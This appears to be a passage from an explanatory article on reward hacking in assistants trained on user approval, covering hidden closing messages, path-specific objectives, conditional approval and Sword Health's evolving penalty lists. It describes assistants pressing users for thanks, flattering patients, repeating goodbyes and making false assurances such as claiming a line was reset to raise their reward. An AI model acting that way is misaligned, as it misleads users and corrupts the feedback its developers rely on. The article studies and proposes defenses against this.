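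Missing replies also create a new way to raise the score. Suppose an assistant fixes the phone for 60 of every 100 users. If 20% of the users it helped answer the text, compared with 10% of the others, the company receives 12 good reports and 4 bad ones, and the assistant's success rate appears to be 75%. If the assistant then learns to tell cheerful users to look out for the text, and 30% of the users it helped now answer, the apparent success rate rises to 82%, even though the assistant fixes no more phones than before. The company could limit this by calling a random sample of users until nearly all of them had answered, but each answer would cost more.

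Late answers are also awkward to use in training. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, but a real customer has only one conversation. The company would probably have to train a reward model to predict customers' answers from transcripts, as Meta did with heart reactions, and a policy could learn to exploit that model's errors. A simulated user can give a private rating immediately, but the rating still depends on what the policy has told the simulated user.

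### Hiding the user's last words

It would take less work to remove the user's thanks before the grader reads the transcript. Developers could cut everything after the help itself, or only the thanks that the assistant asked for. Either way, a closing line like "Are you happy with my help?" would do less to raise the policy's reward.

How much real information the grader loses when messages are hidden depends on what the user said. In the earlier invented examples, the assistant helped 60% of users. A grader that scored every conversation 0.60 would have an average squared error of 0.24, counting help as 1 and no help as 0. Knowing whether a user gave unprompted thanks reduces the error only to about 0.22, so hiding those thanks loses little information. Knowing the answer to "Does a web page open now, or do you still get an error?" reduces it to about 0.13. Cutting every closing turn would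 therefore remove the best evidence in the chat, including messages such as "No, still nothing."

The grader would then have to judge the advice by how it reads, which could favour advice that only sounds right, like the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted.

Hiding only solicited thanks from the grader keeps the informative answers, but it requires a way to identify which thanks the assistant solicited. The effect on reward also depends on what the grader sees in place of the hidden thanks. If the user seems to have left in silence, the naive grader described earlier awards 0.525. An assistant that doesn't press for thanks averages 0.60, so pressing would lower the policy's reward. If a note marks where thanks were removed, the grader can award 0.60 instead, and pressing makes no difference. Spontaneous thanks from a misled user would still count, as they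 would under a discount for solicited thanks.

Nobody seems to have tested either version in training. The closest evidence comes from Meta, where the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often even though the heart model was not given the user's next message.

### Giving no credit for changing the user's mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects of its actions that don't pass through a "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

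Write a for the agent's action, R for the reward and Z for the delicate part of the world:

ordinary objective = E[ R(a, Z as it is after a) ]

path-specific objective = E[ R(a, Z as it would be after a default action) ]

In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but someone is blocking it, standing beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way.

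In a support chat, the delicate part could be the user's judgement of the help, and the default action could be to give the advice and stop. Pressing for thanks or giving a false assurance would then earn nothing. Farquhar and colleagues say their method generalises earlier proposals, including Armstrong and colleagues' fixed-behaviour baseline.

But if the user's words are the only evidence, a real repair also affects the reward through her judgement, because she notices that the phone works and says yes. The method removes the phone's effect on her judgement along with the effect of the assistant's wording, so fixing the phone would earn no reward either. The method therefore needs some reward that doesn't depend on the user, such as one based on a log of the phone line. A narrower version might let her judgement respond to the phone but not to the wording. Even that would give no reward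 for telling a worried traveller that the "R" on her screen only means roaming, because changing her mind was the help she needed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems that recommend articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

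They point out that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are also unlikely to do harm. A language model that already tends to output "All sorted?" might continue to do so after the incentive is removed. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't provide the numbers the method needs. The calculation combines the state of the phone after the reply with the judgement the user would have formed without the reply, and no real user is in both situations. A developer would have to rely on assumptions or simulated users.

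### Making approval conditional on help

Meta's chatbot was trained with separate weights for hearts and helpfulness, so a large enough gain in hearts could make up for less helpful replies. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would prevent this. They expect a helpfulness model to score a "bye" highly when the user is ready to leave, but not when the chatbot keeps repeating it. They left the idea for future work, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in their live test.

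In the phone example, a user's polite yes to "All sorted now?" would earn nothing if the helpfulness model scored the bad advice below the threshold. But once a reply passed the threshold, a goodbye that attracts hearts would still earn extra reward. A convincing false claim could also pass if the helpfulness model couldn't check it.

### Adding penalties as new habits appear

At the health company Sword Health, Baldo and colleagues tried to catch bad habits while they were spreading through their counselling model's replies. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 of the replies and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to favour. If it found the same fault in replies to at least two prompts, it could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every new reply against that list:

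reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty was removed from the list once the sampled replies stopped triggering it. The counselling was tested for improvement on MindEval, an outside benchmark in which one language model plays 50 patients and another rates each ten-turn conversation from 1 to 6.

| Training reward | Best MindEval score | Average near the end |
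|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

With the reward model alone, its own score kept rising while the benchmark score fell.

About half of the final gap comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, how natural and unrepetitive the replies are. Many of the penalties target similar qualities, though the model trained with penalties also scored higher on the other four criteria. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark and found a gap of 0.45. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64. No patients or clinicians rated the conversations, and the comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

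Longer conversations didn't prevent the decline. In the multi-turn experiment, the counselling model wrote up to four replies, and the reward was their average score. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

Retraining the reward model didn't prevent it either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the penalised habits to the original 30,000 or so. When they trained on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score fell again. When they added penalties, the list filled with mostly different habits. The old reward model ranked 78.5% of test pairs correctly and the new one 78.6%, so this standard accuracy test revealed little about which habits either would encourage.

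Several of the habits penalised in the multi-turn experiment resemble requests for approval or leading questions:

- ending with a formula such as "Anything else I can support you with?"
- calling a patient's idea "clever" or "perfect" when the patient had only agreed to something minor
- asking either-or questions that steer the patient toward the counsellor's own interpretations

With the retrained reward model, the list included asking patients what they had noticed during an exercise they had not yet tried, and curt sign-offs such as "Talk soon", which resemble the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot.

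The study rewarded the counsellor's replies, so it doesn't show that these habits drew thanks or agreement from patients. A language model also classified which habits were faults, and its instructions listed stacked questions and formulaic openers and closers among typical faults. Some of the penalised questions may be useful. A patient with a second problem might need to hear "Anything else you'd like to go over?", even if it could be worded better.

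The method adds the extra work of having a judge read every reply, and it can respond only to habits that have already appeared. It could still improve on a fixed filter like the one in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, because an evolving list might catch a replacement habit as it spread. But if the judge can't see the phone company's reset tool, it can't tell whether "I've reset your line" is true.
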